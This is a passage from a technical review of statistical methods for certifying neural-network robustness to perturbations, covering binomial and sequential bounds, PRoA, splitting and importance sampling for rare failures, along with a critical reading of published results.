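The Clopper–Pearson bound uses the exact binomial distribution of the number of failures. Its upper limit is the largest p for which the probability of k or fewer failures in n draws is at least δ. For 30 failures in 1,000 draws, the limit is about 5.5%. Voráček (2024), in *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness*, points out that this bound is slightly too cautious, because n draws have only n + 1 possible outcomes and so its error probability can equal δ for only a few values of p. Adding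 a random number to the calculation removes this excess caution.

When no failures occur, the Clopper–Pearson bound reduces to the rule behind the 59 and 180 perturbations in the first section. A network with failure probability τ survives n draws with probability (1 − τ)ⁿ, and this has to be at most δ, so

n ≥ ln(1/δ) / −ln(1 − τ).

An assessment can allow for one failure by using more draws. At τ = 5% and δ = 10⁻⁴, 230 draws with one failure give the same guarantee as 180 with none, provided the assessor chose 230 beforehand. A shorter run without failures is much weaker evidence. *ProCerDCL* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a 1% failure probability, at which 100 draws in a row are free of failures 37% of the time.

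The choice of bound matters more as the tolerance τ shrinks. With no failures, the exact rule needs a number of samples proportional to 1/τ, while Hoeffding's inequality needs a number proportional to 1/τ². At a tolerance of 0.1% and δ = 10⁻⁴, the exact rule needs 9,206 samples and Hoeffding's inequality needs almost five million.

Chernoff bounds are a family of inequalities that, like the exact bound, get narrower for small probabilities. Baluta, Chua and colleagues (2020), in *Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks*, built a tester on them for additive perturbations. It takes two thresholds τ₁ < τ₂ and separates failure probabilities up to τ₁ from those above τ₂ with

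N = (√(3τ₁) + √(2τ₂))² / (τ₂ − τ₁)² · ln(1/δ)

samples. For τ₁ = 0 and τ₂ = 5%, again at δ = 10⁻⁴, this comes to 369, twice the exact number but far below Hoeffding's.

N falls quickly as the thresholds move apart, so their program, PROVERO, starts with widely separated thresholds, which need few samples. If the tolerance is 10% and one of these early tests shows that the failure probability is above 25%, the picture has failed and no finer test is necessary. In their example, the tolerance is 10%, the required precision is 0.1 percentage points and δ is 1%. Estimating the failure probability to that precision would take over 55 million samples, but if the true value is 30%, PROVERO rejects the picture after 4,246. Its guarantee allows either answer when the failure probability is slightly above the tolerance, so in this example an approval only rules out failure probabilities above 10.1%.

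### Stopping when the result looks good

All the bounds so far assume that the assessor fixes n before looking at any results. The stated confidence is false if assessors instead check the results as they come in and keep drawing samples until the bound lets them approve the picture.

Take a network whose failure probability is exactly 5%, and an assessor who wants 95% confidence that it is lower. The Clopper–Pearson bound allows approval in each of these cases, among others:

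| Draws | Failures allowed | Chance of a wrong approval at this check or an earlier one |
|---|---|---|
| 59 | 0 | 4.8% |
| 93 | 1 | 7.5% |
| 124 | 2 | 9.3% |
| 153 | 3 | 10.6% |
| 181 | 4 | 11.7% |

Each rule on its own has an error of at most 5%, but an assessor who goes down the list and stops at the first success has an error of more than 10% by the last row.

With an unlimited number of checks, this network is certain to be wrongly approved. The general result comes from Zhao, Zhou and colleagues (2016), in *Adaptive Concentration Inequalities for Sequential Decision Problems*. They treat the running count as a random walk, a sum of random steps with mean zero. A fixed-sample bound on the distance from zero grows as √n, and they prove that a random walk eventually crosses any such bound. In their simulation of 1,000 walks, about a quarter crossed the 5% Hoeffding bound within 100,000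 steps.

A bound is safe under every stopping rule only if the walk is unlikely ever to cross it, since one rule is to stop when the walk crosses it. One remedy is to divide δ among the checks, as Baluta and colleagues do by giving each test that PROVERO might run an equal share. Another is to widen the bound slightly at every step. Zhao and colleagues show that an extra term of the order of log log n, which grows very slowly, is enough. None of their 1,000 simulated walks crossed the wider bound.

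### PRoA step by step

PRoA uses this wider line. For one picture, the procedure of Zhang and colleagues runs as follows:

1. Run the network on the unchanged picture and compute d, half the gap between the two highest scores.
2. Draw a batch of values of θ, perturb the picture with each and run the network on the results.
3. Count a perturbed picture as stable if every one of its scores differs from the original score by less than d.
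4. Compute q̂, the share of unstable pictures among all n drawn so far, and the width ε(δ, n).
5. Approve the picture if q̂ + ε ≤ τ, and reject it if q̂ − ε > τ. Otherwise draw another batch, unless n has reached a preset limit, in which case the picture stays undecided.

Step 3 is the margin test. If the original scores are 0.80 for "truck", 0.15 for "car" and 0.05 for "ship", then d = 0.325. A perturbation that moves every score by less than 0.325 keeps "truck" above 0.475 and the other two scores below it, so the label cannot change.

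The width in step 4 is

ε(δ, n) = √( [ 0.6 · ln(log₁.₁ n + 1) + ln(24/δ)/1.8 ] / n ),

where log₁.₁ is the logarithm to base 1.1. The 0.6 and the 1.1 are values that Zhao and colleagues recommend for two free constants, a and c, in their theorem. With a third constant, b, the theorem limits the chance of ever crossing the line on one side to ζ(2a/c) · e^(−2b/c), where ζ is the Riemann zeta function. For the recommended values, ζ(2a/c) is about 11.6, and they round the whole expression up to 12 · e^(−1.8b). PRoA needs protection on both sides, which doubles 12 to 24. Setting the result equal to δ and solving for b gives ln(24/δ)/1.8. Going from 10,000 samples to a million raises the expression in square brackets by only about 2.5% at δ = 10⁻⁴, so the width still shrinks almost as fast as 1/√n.

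Step 5 of the printed algorithm has a small error. As written, the program continues if "either condition" is not satisfied, but the two conditions can never both hold, so it would never return a verdict. Zhang and colleagues must mean that the program continues if neither condition holds.

### An example at a tolerance of 5%

Let τ = 5% and δ = 10⁻⁴, and suppose that no sampled perturbation fails the margin test. PRoA can approve the picture once ε falls to 5%, which happens at n = 3,827. The two terms in the brackets are then 2.68 and 6.88. Their sum divided by 3,827 is 0.0025, and the square root of that is 0.05. For the same conclusion, Hoeffding's inequality with a fixed sample size needs 1,981 draws, and the exact binomial rule needs 180.

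So PRoA needs about 21 times as many samples as the exact rule. The freedom to stop at any time accounts for a factor of only 1.9, and the other factor, 11, comes from using a Hoeffding-type bound, which allows for as much variation as a coin toss has, even when failures are rare. Zhao and colleagues tested their line on outcomes that were nearly as balanced as a coin toss, and so far more balanced than outcomes at a 5% tolerance. The line had little slack in those tests, since halving it made the test about four times faster but pushed its accuracy below the required 95%.

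The wide bound also leaves many pictures undecided. After 10,000 samples, ε is 3.1 percentage points, so PRoA reaches no verdict if the observed failure rate is between 1.9% and 8.1%. A picture with a true rate of 3% is well within the tolerance but will nearly always be undecided. With a fixed sample of 10,000, the undecided range is about 2.8% to 7.2% for Hoeffding's inequality and 4.2% to 5.8% for the exact binomial bound.

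*ProTIP* (2024) nevertheless applies the same bound, again with a limit on the number of samples, to programs that generate pictures from text.

### Bounds from betting

A confidence sequence gives an interval after each draw, and with probability at least 1 − δ, every interval contains the true value. An assessor can therefore stop sampling at any time without losing this guarantee. The interval width used in PRoA gives such a sequence, but much narrower ones exist.

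Some of the best bounds come from an imaginary betting game, which Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020) describe in *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting*. To test whether the failure probability is 5%, a gambler starts with one unit of money and bets on every draw. The payouts are fair if the probability really is 5%: money staked on "failure" returns twenty times the stake when the network fails, and money staked on "no failure" returns 1/0.95 times the stake when it doesn't. If the probability is 5%, no strategy makes a profit on average, and the chance that the gambler's money ever reaches 10,000 units is at most 1 in 10,000. If it does reach 10,000, the assessor can reject 5% at δ = 10⁻⁴.

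Voráček gives a simple strategy for yes-or-no outcomes. After t draws with H failures, the gambler stakes the share (H + 0.5)/(t + 1) of the money on "failure" and the rest on "no failure". In a run without failures, the gambler's fortune falls to 0.53 after the first bet, because that bet puts half the money on each outcome. By the third draw it is down to 0.36. From the tenth draw on, the gambler stakes at most 5% of the money on "failure", and the fortune no longer falls. It passes 10,000 at draw 245, so being able to stop at any time takes only 65 more draws than the exact rule with a fixed sample.

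The table shows how many samples each method needs for a verdict at τ = 5% and δ = 10⁻⁴, if the observed failure rate stays constant. All figures except those for 0% are rounded.

| Observed failure rate | Verdict | PRoA's width | Voráček's betting bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | approve | 3,827 | 245 |
| 1% | approve | 6,000 | 510 |
| 3% | approve | 24,200 | 2,700 |
| 4% | approve | 97,600 | 12,600 |
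| 10% | reject | 3,800 | 610 |
| 20% | reject | 420 | 80 |

After 10,000 samples, the betting bound is inconclusive only when the observed failure rate is between about 3.9% and 6.2%. Using this bound would require no other changes to PRoA, because it uses the same list of stable and unstable results.

Voráček's experiments use randomized smoothing, which replaces a classifier with its majority vote over random perturbations and also requires estimating a probability by sampling. The older method tries 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 120,000 samples in turn, allotting a quarter of the permitted error to each attempt. On CIFAR-10, it needed an average of 1,976 samples to decide the easiest of three tasks, while betting needed 531. On the hardest task, the older method averaged 4,623 samples and betting averaged 2,130.

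As an alternative to betting, *Near-Optimal Confidence Sequences for Bounded Random Variables* (2020) starts from a sharper inequality by the mathematician Bentkus. Voráček also describes another alternative, which calculates exact binomial bounds only after 2, 4, 8, 16 draws and so on, and gives each successive check a smaller share of δ. This method is easy to program but can waste samples between checks. In the example without failures, it falls just short of approval at 256 draws, so approval comes only at 512.

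The newest of these tests, ProCerDCL, checks whether a network still gives the same answers after a compiler has rewritten it to run faster. It uses either corrected exact bounds or a confidence sequence. Li and colleagues compared it with PROVERO on additive noise around single inputs, and PROVERO needed 3.6 to 4.2 times as many samples. ProCerDCL also has no gap above the tolerance, unlike PROVERO. It approves only if the evidence puts the failure probability at or below the tolerance itself, and it returns no verdict when the evidence is insufficient. At a tolerance of 0.1%, it approved 817 of 840 cases, rejected 4 and left 19 undecided.

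### PRoA's results on CIFAR-10

Zhang and colleagues tested PRoA on a ResNet-18 with ordinary training, using 1,000 random CIFAR-10 test pictures and a tolerance of 5%. They compared the share of approved pictures, which they call probabilistically certified accuracy, with the network's accuracy under random perturbations and its accuracy under the worst perturbation on a grid. They also adapted SRC, an earlier method that applies Hoeffding's inequality to a fixed number of samples.

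| Change | Worst on the grid | Random | SRC, δ = 10⁻⁴ | PRoA, δ = 10⁻⁴ | PRoA, δ = 10⁻³⁰ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation | 26.9% | 76.8% | 24.8% | 32.0% | 30.3% |
| Translation | 62.8% | 89.6% | 66.6% | 79.4% | 77.5% |
| Scaling | 45.4% | 86.9% | 49.7% | 67.1% | 63.3% |
| Hue | 76.9% | 89.9% | 75.0% | 79.6% | 79.5% |
| Saturation | 92.3% | 93.9% | 95.3% | 96.4% | 95.6% |
| Brightness and contrast | 72.6% | 92.7% | 76.2% | 84.1% | 83.8% |
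| Gaussian blur | 1.0% | 18.1% | 3.3% | 3.4% | 3.6% |

The network is right on 76.8% of randomly rotated pictures, but PRoA approves only 32.0% of the pictures at the 5% tolerance. Much of this difference may be real, since a picture on which the network fails at one angle in five counts as 80% correct in the average but can't be approved. Some of it may come from the method. Zhang and colleagues don't report how many pictures stay within the tolerance by a simple count of wrong labels, so their results don't show how much of the difference comes from each source.

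Demanding far more confidence reduces the share of approvals only slightly. In the last row it rises, and for brightness and contrast it is 84.8% at δ = 10⁻¹⁵ compared with 84.1% at 10⁻⁴. A stricter δ could not produce more approvals on the same pictures and samples, so differences of this size must be due to chance or a change in the set-up between runs.

The sample limit also can't have been the same everywhere. Zhang and colleagues mention a limit of 10,000 for one experiment. At δ = 10⁻³⁰, PRoA needs about 17,170 samples to approve even a picture with no failures, so under that limit the last column would contain only zeros.

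The experiment with the stated limit covered 500 pictures under changes of brightness and contrast, at δ = 10⁻¹⁰. PRoA approved 434, rejected 52 and left 14 undecided. At this δ, the undecided range at the limit runs from 0.8% to 9.2%, so very few pictures had failure rates near the tolerance. This favours sampling in general, because clear cases need few samples. SRC reached no verdict on 82 of the pictures, and PRoA decided 80 of those.

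The two methods contradicted each other on 68 pictures. PRoA rejected 32 that SRC had certified and approved 36 that SRC had not. If both methods had measured the same probability, they should almost never have contradicted each other at such a small δ. The margin test could explain the 32 if SRC counted wrong labels, but it can't explain the 36. Zhang and colleagues do not discuss them.

### What the margin test gets wrong

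Passing the margin test guarantees that the label stays the same, but the label can also stay the same when the test fails. If a rotation changes the scores of the truck picture with d = 0.325 to 0.45, 0.35 and 0.20, the answer is still "truck", but PRoA counts a failure because the top score has moved by 0.35, which is more than d. PRoA can also count an improvement as a failure. If the original scores are 0.55 and 0.45, then d is 0.05, and a perturbation that raises the right label's score to 0.90 fails the test.

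PRoA's approvals therefore remain valid for pictures that the network originally classifies correctly, but a rejection shows only that more than 5% of perturbations move the scores too far. The network might still give the right label every time. As a result, certified accuracy can be lower than accuracy under grid search, as it is for some of the adversarially trained networks in the same paper. For one of them, certified accuracy for rotation is 12.9%, compared with 16.7% under grid search. If a network labels a picture correctly at every angle on a reasonably fine grid, its failure probability for that picture is very probably below 5%, so PRoA should have approved the pictures that passed the grid search but were rejected.

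The test also depends on how confident the network's scores are. Multiplying all the raw scores by ten before the softmax changes no label, but it can change the test's result. In the example with 0.55 and 0.45, the original scores become 0.88 and 0.12, and the perturbed score of 0.90 becomes practically 1. The score now moves by 0.12, well below the new d of 0.38, so the same perturbation passes. Comparing two networks with this test therefore partly measures how sharply each one separates its scores.

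Counting wrong labels directly would avoid both problems and take no extra runs of the network. It would also count errors on pictures that the network gets wrong from the start. The margin test compares the new scores with the old ones and ignores the true label, so a stable wrong answer passes. The printed algorithm checks whether the original answer is correct, but no later step uses the result.

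### PRoA's results on ImageNet

Zhang and colleagues then assessed four ready-made ImageNet networks: MobileNetV2, EfficientNet-B0, a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer, which processes a picture as a sequence of small patches. The rotation range here was ±30° instead of ±35°. These are the shares of pictures that PRoA approved at a tolerance of 5% and δ = 10⁻¹⁰:

| Change | MobileNet | EfficientNet | ResNet | Vision transformer |
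|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation | 43% | 49% | 54% | 41% |
| Translation | 47% | 57% | 57% | 49% |
| Scaling | 44% | 51% | 54% | 43% |
| Hue | 48% | 57% | 63% | 54% |
| Saturation | 72% | 81% | 86% | 73% |
| Brightness and contrast | 62% | 65% | 40% | 34% |
| Gaussian blur | 8% | 17% | 17% | 30% |

The vision transformer has the highest accuracy of the four on unchanged pictures, 85.2%, but the lowest approval rate for rotation, scaling, and brightness and contrast. It is the best of the four under blur. Some of this may reflect how the networks distribute their scores, because of the margin test. The ResNet's 86% for saturation is odd because its listed accuracy on unchanged pictures is 80.1%. Either the sample of pictures was unusually easy, or the count includes pictures that the network classifies wrongly but consistently.

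In a separate run on 500 pictures at δ = 10⁻⁴, PRoA approved 57.8% for the ResNet under rotation. This is the share of pictures for which PRoA found the failure probability to be below 5%, although the text mistakenly describes it as the share above 5%. The 99.99% confidence applies to each picture separately, so over 500 pictures the chance of at least one false approval could be as high as 5%.

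On a desktop computer with one graphics card, the average time per picture ranged from about 4 seconds for MobileNet under blur to 71 seconds for the vision transformer under changes of brightness and contrast. Zhang and colleagues report the average number of samples for three of the seven changes, and it ranged from 2,420 to 9,950. Blur was the quickest change for every network because most blurred pictures fail so often that PRoA can reject them early. In the slowest case, the average time was 71 seconds and the standard deviation was 107, so some pictures must have taken far more than the average of 9,950 samples. This is further evidence that the limit of 10,000 did not apply here.

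PRoA approved more pictures than both baselines in 24 of the 28 combinations of network and change, tied for first in one and came second in three. The baselines were SRC and the Agresti–Coull interval, an approximate confidence interval based on the bell curve, although the appendix gives the formula for the closely related Wilson interval instead. PRoA was usually slower than both baselines, but it was the fastest under blur.

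This is weak evidence that PRoA's bound is better, because with equal numbers of samples it is the widest of the three. After 10,000 draws at δ = 10⁻¹⁰, it allows approval only if the observed rate is at most 0.8%, compared with 1.6% for Hoeffding's inequality with a fixed sample and about 3.6% for the Wilson formula. PRoA's lead must therefore come from drawing more samples on difficult pictures or from how Zhang and colleagues set up the baselines. They don't state how many samples the baselines used.

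Some of the baseline figures also look wrong. The Agresti–Coull approval rate is eight percentage points higher for EfficientNet than for MobileNet for six of the seven changes, and seven points higher for the other. The two networks' average times are the same to a hundredth of a second in six rows and differ by one hundredth in the other. Two different networks are unlikely to produce this pattern by chance, so at least one of these columns probably contains a copying error.

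The parameter ranges are uncertain too. The ranges for hue and saturation conflict, and so do those for scaling. The results table gives the scaling range as −70% to 130%, while the appendix gives factors from 0.7 to 1.3. The appendix must be right about scaling, since a negative factor would flip the picture.

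## What can be done when failures are too rare to sample?

If the tolerated failure rate is 5%, a few hundred random perturbations are enough to approve a reliable picture. If it is one in a billion, plain sampling becomes impractical. *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (Monteiro, Morio and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual rule that estimating a probability of about 10⁻ʳ with a relative error of 10% takes 10^(r+2) samples. With n samples and a failure probability p, the estimate's relative standard deviation is about 1/√(np), which is 10% when the sample contains about 100 failures.

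For one failure in a billion, that means 10¹¹ runs of the network. Webb and colleagues needed about an hour for five million runs of a DenseNet, an image classifier with about two million parameters. At that speed, 10¹¹ runs take more than two years for a single picture. Showing only that the failure probability is below one in a billion takes fewer runs, but at δ = 10⁻⁴ it still requires 9.2 billion runs without a failure, or about 77 days.

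### Splitting a rare event into common ones

Adaptive multilevel splitting replaces one rare event with a chain of fairly common ones. It uses the score s from the first section, which is negative while the network is right and reaches zero at a failure. With levels L₁ < L₂ < … < L_K = 0,

p = P(s ≥ L₁) · P(s ≥ L₂ | s ≥ L₁) · … · P(s ≥ 0 | s ≥ L_{K−1}).

The procedure of Webb and colleagues runs as follows:

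1. Draw N perturbations from the perturbation distribution and compute their scores.
2. Set the level so that a share ρ of the samples, for example 10%, lies above it.
3. Discard the other samples and copy survivors at random until there are N again.
4. Move every copy M times. Each move proposes a small random change and rejects it if the score would fall below the level. A second check, the Metropolis–Hastings rule, keeps the samples in proportion to the original distribution.
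5. Repeat from step 2 until the level reaches zero, then multiply the shares.

Suppose the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ and the boundary is flat and 4.8σ away, so that the true failure probability is 7.9 × 10⁻⁷. We can measure the score as the distance past the boundary. With N = 10,000 and ρ = 10%, a typical run looks like this:

| Level | Score at the level | Samples above it | Product so far |
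|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −3.52σ | 1,000 | 10⁻¹ |
| 2 | −2.47σ | 1,000 | 10⁻² |
| 3 | −1.71σ | 1,000 | 10⁻³ |
| 4 | −1.08σ | 1,000 | 10⁻⁴ |
| 5 | −0.54σ | 1,000 | 10⁻⁵ |
| 6 | 0 | 793 | 7.9 × 10⁻⁷ |

If the samples at each level were independent, the relative error of the result would be about 7.5%. With M = 1,000, a setting Webb and colleagues use, the run takes about 50 million network evaluations, because five of the six levels need 10,000 × 1,000 moves. Plain sampling needs about 220 million for the same error, so the saving is modest. At a failure probability of 10⁻¹², splitting needs twelve levels and about 110 million evaluations, while plain sampling needs almost 10¹⁴.

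If no failure exists, the level never reaches zero, so Webb and colleagues stop when the product falls below a preset minimum and report a probability of zero. In one experiment the minimum was e⁻²⁵⁰, or about 10⁻¹⁰⁹.

They first tested the method on a small network that predicts from six numbers whether two cars will collide. Formal verification had shown that 172 of 500 properties of this network could be violated. Splitting found violations of all 172, whereas plain sampling with ten billion draws per property missed eight of the rarest. The two methods' estimates agreed where plain sampling gave a reliable value. A splitting run typically took 3 seconds, compared with about 3 minutes for plain sampling.

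Tests on images with additive noise compared splitting with plain sampling, using five billion plain samples for small MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks and five million for the DenseNet. On the DenseNet, splitting took 5 to 15 minutes and agreed with the plain estimate, which took an hour. But five million samples give an error below 10% only for failure probabilities above 1 in 50,000, so this agreement is weak evidence that splitting is accurate for the much rarer failures it is meant for. Splitting also needed more moves for larger inputs. 250 moves per level gave acceptable accuracy on MNIST, but not on CIFAR-10, which has about four times as many pixel values.

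### Replacing one sample at a time

*Efficient Statistical Assessment of Neural Network Corruption Robustness* (Tit, Furon and Rousset, 2021) uses a variant called the last-particle method. It discards only the sample with the lowest score, copies one of the others and moves the copy t times. Each round multiplies the estimate by 1 − 1/N.

The advantage is that the error is easy to calculate. If every replacement is independent of the other samples, the number of steps before all samples are failures has a Poisson distribution with mean −N ln p. If a run with N = 100 takes 1,400 steps, the estimate of p is 0.99¹⁴⁰⁰, or 7.7 × 10⁻⁷. A Poisson count of 1,400 has a standard deviation of about 37, so an approximate 95% interval for the mean is 1,327 to 1,473, which puts p between 4.0 × 10⁻⁷ and 1.7 × 10⁻⁶.

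Tit and colleagues mostly use the law for a test instead. The assessor chooses a critical probability and an accepted chance of wrong approval, and the law gives the number of steps a run must complete without a failure to justify approval. For a critical probability of 10⁻¹⁰, a 1% chance of wrong approval and N = 2, the run must last 64 steps. With 40 moves per step, the test takes about 2,600 network evaluations, whereas plain sampling would need 46 billion draws without a failure.

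With only two samples, however, the test is imprecise. A network with a failure probability of 10⁻¹², a hundred times below the limit, passes in only about one run in seven. More samples make the test more precise, but the computation grows in proportion to their number.

The researchers compared their test with a complete verifier, a program that either proves a property or finds a violation, on 225 cases from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. They set the critical probability to 10⁻⁵⁰. The test approved all 107 cases that the verifier had proved, but also nine that the verifier had not proved. Ten repetitions gave the same decisions.

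Tit and colleagues say the nine cases occurred because 10⁻⁵⁰ was not low enough. This is hard to accept because these networks have only five inputs. A box that fills 10⁻⁵⁰ of the input range therefore has at least one side no longer than 10⁻¹⁰ of that input's range, which is usually too small for single-precision numbers to resolve. It seems more likely that in at least some of the nine cases the two samples settled in the wrong part of the input range.

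The test approved 71% of 100 ImageNet pictures for MobileNet and 81% for a ResNet-50, with additive noise of up to 0.02 and a critical probability of 10⁻¹⁵. Each picture took about 1,400 evaluations and 21 seconds for MobileNet, and about 1,500 evaluations and 34 seconds for the ResNet-50. Nobody has a reference value for these pictures, because plain sampling would need more than 10¹⁵ draws.

### Following the gradient

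Small random moves, like random noise, run almost parallel to the decision boundary, so they approach it slowly. The gradient of the score with respect to the input gives a better direction, because it points where the score rises fastest. Backpropagation, the calculation used to train neural networks, can also compute this gradient.

Tit, Furon and Rousset (2023), in *Gradient-Informed Neural Network Statistical Robustness Estimation*, build this into the moves. They replace the hard levels with a smooth penalty. Let V be the amount by which the score falls short of zero, with V = 0 for a failure. Each sample gets the weight e^(−βV). At β = 0 all samples count equally, and as β grows, the weight shifts towards failures. Raising β in stages β₀ = 0 < β₁ < … gives

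p = product over all stages k of the average of e^(−(β_{k+1} − β_k)V),

where the last stage takes β to infinity and so counts only failures. Between stages, a Langevin move pushes each sample a little in the direction that reduces V, adds random noise, and then accepts or rejects the result so that the distribution stays correct. A Hamiltonian move makes several such steps with momentum before the decision.

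In a linear problem with known failure probabilities, the gradient methods had a smaller average error for a given number of evaluations, counting each gradient as two evaluations. With a failure probability of 10⁻⁶, this advantage disappeared once the number of evaluations was large, but it remained with a probability of 10⁻¹².

For an MNIST network with noise of up to 0.15, Webb and colleagues' version of splitting needed at least 500 moves per stage to reach the reference value, while ten Hamiltonian moves per stage were enough. The reference value came from a long run of the Hamiltonian method, so a flaw in that method could have affected both the reference value and the Hamiltonian result. The other methods approached the same value as their number of moves grew, which is some reassurance.

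The ImageNet test covered one picture for each of two networks. For the ResNet-18, the older splitting method returned a failure probability of zero even with many samples and moves, while the gradient methods returned positive values. The zero estimate is a dangerous error because a method that explores too slowly makes the network look safer than it is.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling draws from a different distribution, the proposal q, which produces more failures. It then weights each failure by w = (density under the perturbation distribution)/(density under q). The estimated failure rate is the sum of these weights divided by the total number of draws.

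If rotations between −35° and 35° are all equally likely and a network fails only above 34.9°, the failure probability is 0.1/70, or 0.14%. Plain sampling needs about 70,000 draws to estimate this with a 10% error. An assessor who suspects that failures occur near 35° can take half of the draws from the whole range and half from 34° to 35°. About 5.1% of the draws then fail, each with a weight of 0.028. Multiplying these two figures gives 0.14% again, and about 1,900 draws are enough for the same 10% error.

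Drawing half of the sample from the original distribution can also reveal failures outside the region the assessor targeted. Suppose the network also fails below −34.8°, so that the true probability is 0.43%. An assessor who draws only from 34° to 35° misses these failures and reports 0.14% with a small margin of error. With the mixed proposal, the 1,900 draws contain about three of them, each with a weight of 2.

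Choosing q is harder for noise. A proposal that is 1% too wide in every direction barely matters with three parameters. With the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 picture, it raises the average squared weight from 1 to 1.8. With the 150,528 values of a larger picture, the average rises to about five trillion, and a few enormous weights determine the estimate. Webb and colleagues rejected importance sampling for this reason and used splitting instead.

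One way to choose the proposal is to look for failures with an attack first. Tit and Furon (2024) do this in *Fast Reliability Estimation for Neural Networks with Adversarial Attack-Driven Importance Sampling*. They acknowledge that their method depends on how well the attack works and cannot handle inputs as large as ImageNet pictures. They compare it with the first-order reliability method, an older engineering technique that finds the nearest failure and treats the boundary there as flat. For Gaussian noise, this older method gives the formula Φ(−d/σ).

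### Wrong estimates that look right

Both splitting and importance sampling can miss a whole region of failures. Kanjilal and Bect (2026) show this with two Gaussian parameters in *Directional subset simulation method for reliability analysis*. (Engineers call splitting "subset simulation".) Their system fails when the first parameter exceeds 4 or the second exceeds 5. The region where the first exceeds 4 contains more than 99% of the failure probability, but near the starting point the score improves much faster towards the other region. The early levels therefore keep samples that lie towards the less probable region and discard those towards the more probable one.

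The reference value, from 100 million plain samples, is 3.19 × 10⁻⁵. Over 10,000 runs with 500 samples per level, splitting gave an average of 3.23 × 10⁻⁵, about 1% higher. Most single runs were far too low, but a few much higher ones raised the average. A run that finds only the second region should return about 3 × 10⁻⁷, a hundredth of the true value. An assessor usually makes only one run or a handful, so an estimator that is right on average can still be misleading.

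Kanjilal and Bect divide the parameter space into sectors and give each its own levels, so that no direction loses all its samples early. With 500 samples per level, two well-chosen sectors reduced the typical error from a factor of about 80 to about 3, but a badly chosen division left it at about 80. Their simplest default, one sector for each combination of signs, needs 2ⁿ sectors in n dimensions, which is too many for pixel noise.

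Repeating the run is not a reliable check either. In *Safe Cross-Entropy-Based Importance Sampling for Rare Event Simulations*, Gao and Karniadakis (2025) tested a standard adaptive method on a problem with three failure regions. After each round, the method refits its proposal to the failures. In the hardest version of the problem, 50 runs differed from one another by only about 7%, but their average was 24% off because the method kept missing the third region. Their own version first draws from a distribution with heavier tails to reach further out. It reduced the error to 8%, although the variation between runs rose to 15%.

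In *Repulsive normalizing flow mixtures for adaptive importance sampling*, Helal and Elvira (2026) train several proposals together and add a penalty when they become too similar, so that they cover different regions. This makes missing a region less likely but doesn't rule it out.

Correlated samples cause a related problem. After step 3 of the splitting procedure, most samples are copies, and if M is too small, they still resemble the samples they were copied from when the next level is set. Ten thousand samples may then carry only as much information as a few hundred independent ones, so the usual formula understates the error. The last-particle law has the same weakness. Tit and colleagues (2021) prove that the distribution of their levels approaches the ideal one exponentially fast as the number of moves t grows, but they don't say how large t must be for a particular network. Their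 stated error holds for any number of samples N, but only in the limit of many moves.

### The price of a guarantee

Plain sampling has no such condition. The binomial bounds hold for any network and any number of draws, provided the draws are independent. Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, obtain a comparable guarantee for importance sampling. They take a share α of the draws from a region where they expect failures and the rest from the original distribution. No weight can then exceed W = 1/(1 − α), and with probability at least 1 − δ,

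p ≤ Z̄ + √(2V̂ ln(2/δ)/N) + 7W ln(2/δ)/(3(N − 1)),

where Z̄ is the estimate and V̂ the sample variance of the weighted failures. The draws must be independent, and the assessor has to fix the proposal before taking them.

They tested the bound on two control problems. For a car with adaptive cruise control, it approached the reference value, 0.845%, faster than the binomial bound did. For a quadrotor with twelve state variables, a million draws gave a bound of 1.38%, compared with 1.43% from the binomial method and a reference value of about 1.37%. The improvement for the quadrotor is small, and failures are not rare in either problem.

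For very rare failures, the bound does not reduce the number of draws needed. At δ = 10⁻⁴, its last term alone takes 23 billion draws to fall below one in a billion, more than twice the 9.2 billion that the exact binomial rule needs when no failures occur.

Without assumptions about the network, no method of choosing samples can do much better than random sampling. Suppose all perturbations are divided into a billion equally probable cells, and a network fails in one cell, chosen at random, but behaves everywhere else exactly like a network without failures. An assessor who runs it n times finds the failure with a probability of at most n in a billion. Splitting can use far fewer runs only because it assumes that the score rises towards a failure and that the moves can follow that rise. This is plausible for most failures of a trained network, but a large number of samples does not guarantee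 that it is true.

### With one to three parameters

All the splitting and gradient-informed estimators in Zhao's list of studies deal with additive noise, not functional perturbations. That makes sense because failures aren't rare at PRoA's 5% tolerance, and a computer can search a space of one to three parameters directly.

For rotation between −35° and 35°, a grid with steps of 0.1° has 701 angles. It hits every failing interval at least 0.1° wide, which is 0.14% of the range. Repeated halving can then find each edge of a failing interval to within 0.0001° in ten more runs, provided the predicted label changes only once between the grid angles on either side of that edge. The resulting estimate is far more precise than one from a few thousand random draws.

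Three parameters with 100 values each make a million combinations, which would take about 12 minutes to test at the speed of the DenseNet above. Such a grid can still miss a large region. If the network fails in a band that covers 0.9% of one parameter's range, whatever the values of the other two, the band can lie entirely between two grid values. A set of a thousand random draws would miss the band only about once in 8,000 attempts, so adding random draws to the grid is worthwhile.

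When each run takes a lot of computing time, as in a flight simulator, an assessor can fit a surrogate, a faster model that predicts failures from the parameters. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) uses a Gaussian process, which interpolates between tested points and estimates how uncertain its predictions are. The program selects new tests where failures or their boundaries seem likely, then estimates the failure probability by importance sampling. The researchers applied it to a neural network that detects runways in simulated camera images.

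A surrogate of this kind works best when failures form a few connected regions. Engstrom and colleagues found scattered patches of failing angles, which a smooth model can easily miss. In the quadrotor test, the region that Dietrich and colleagues learned with a Gaussian process also left out some failures. Their bound was still valid because part of the sample came from the original distribution.

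Sensor noise makes the problem high-dimensional again. A camera that raises its sensitivity at night, for example, also produces more noise. The perturbed picture is then F_θ(x) + v, where θ has one to three entries and v has one for every pixel value. A grid can still cover θ, but at each grid point the assessor has to estimate the probability that the noise causes a failure, which may be extremely small.

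Even then, the rare-event methods may be needed for only part of the range. Suppose the noise causes a failure with probability 10⁻³ in the darkest 1% of the brightness range and 10⁻¹² everywhere else. The overall failure probability is then about 10⁻⁵, and almost all of it comes from the dark pictures. Drawing 100,000 plain samples from those pictures estimates their failure probability with a relative error of about 10%. The estimate for the brighter pictures could be a thousand times too low without noticeably changing the total. Splitting and gradient-informed moves are needed when failures are rare at every brightness.

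## Which changes should be sampled, and what if the choice is wrong?

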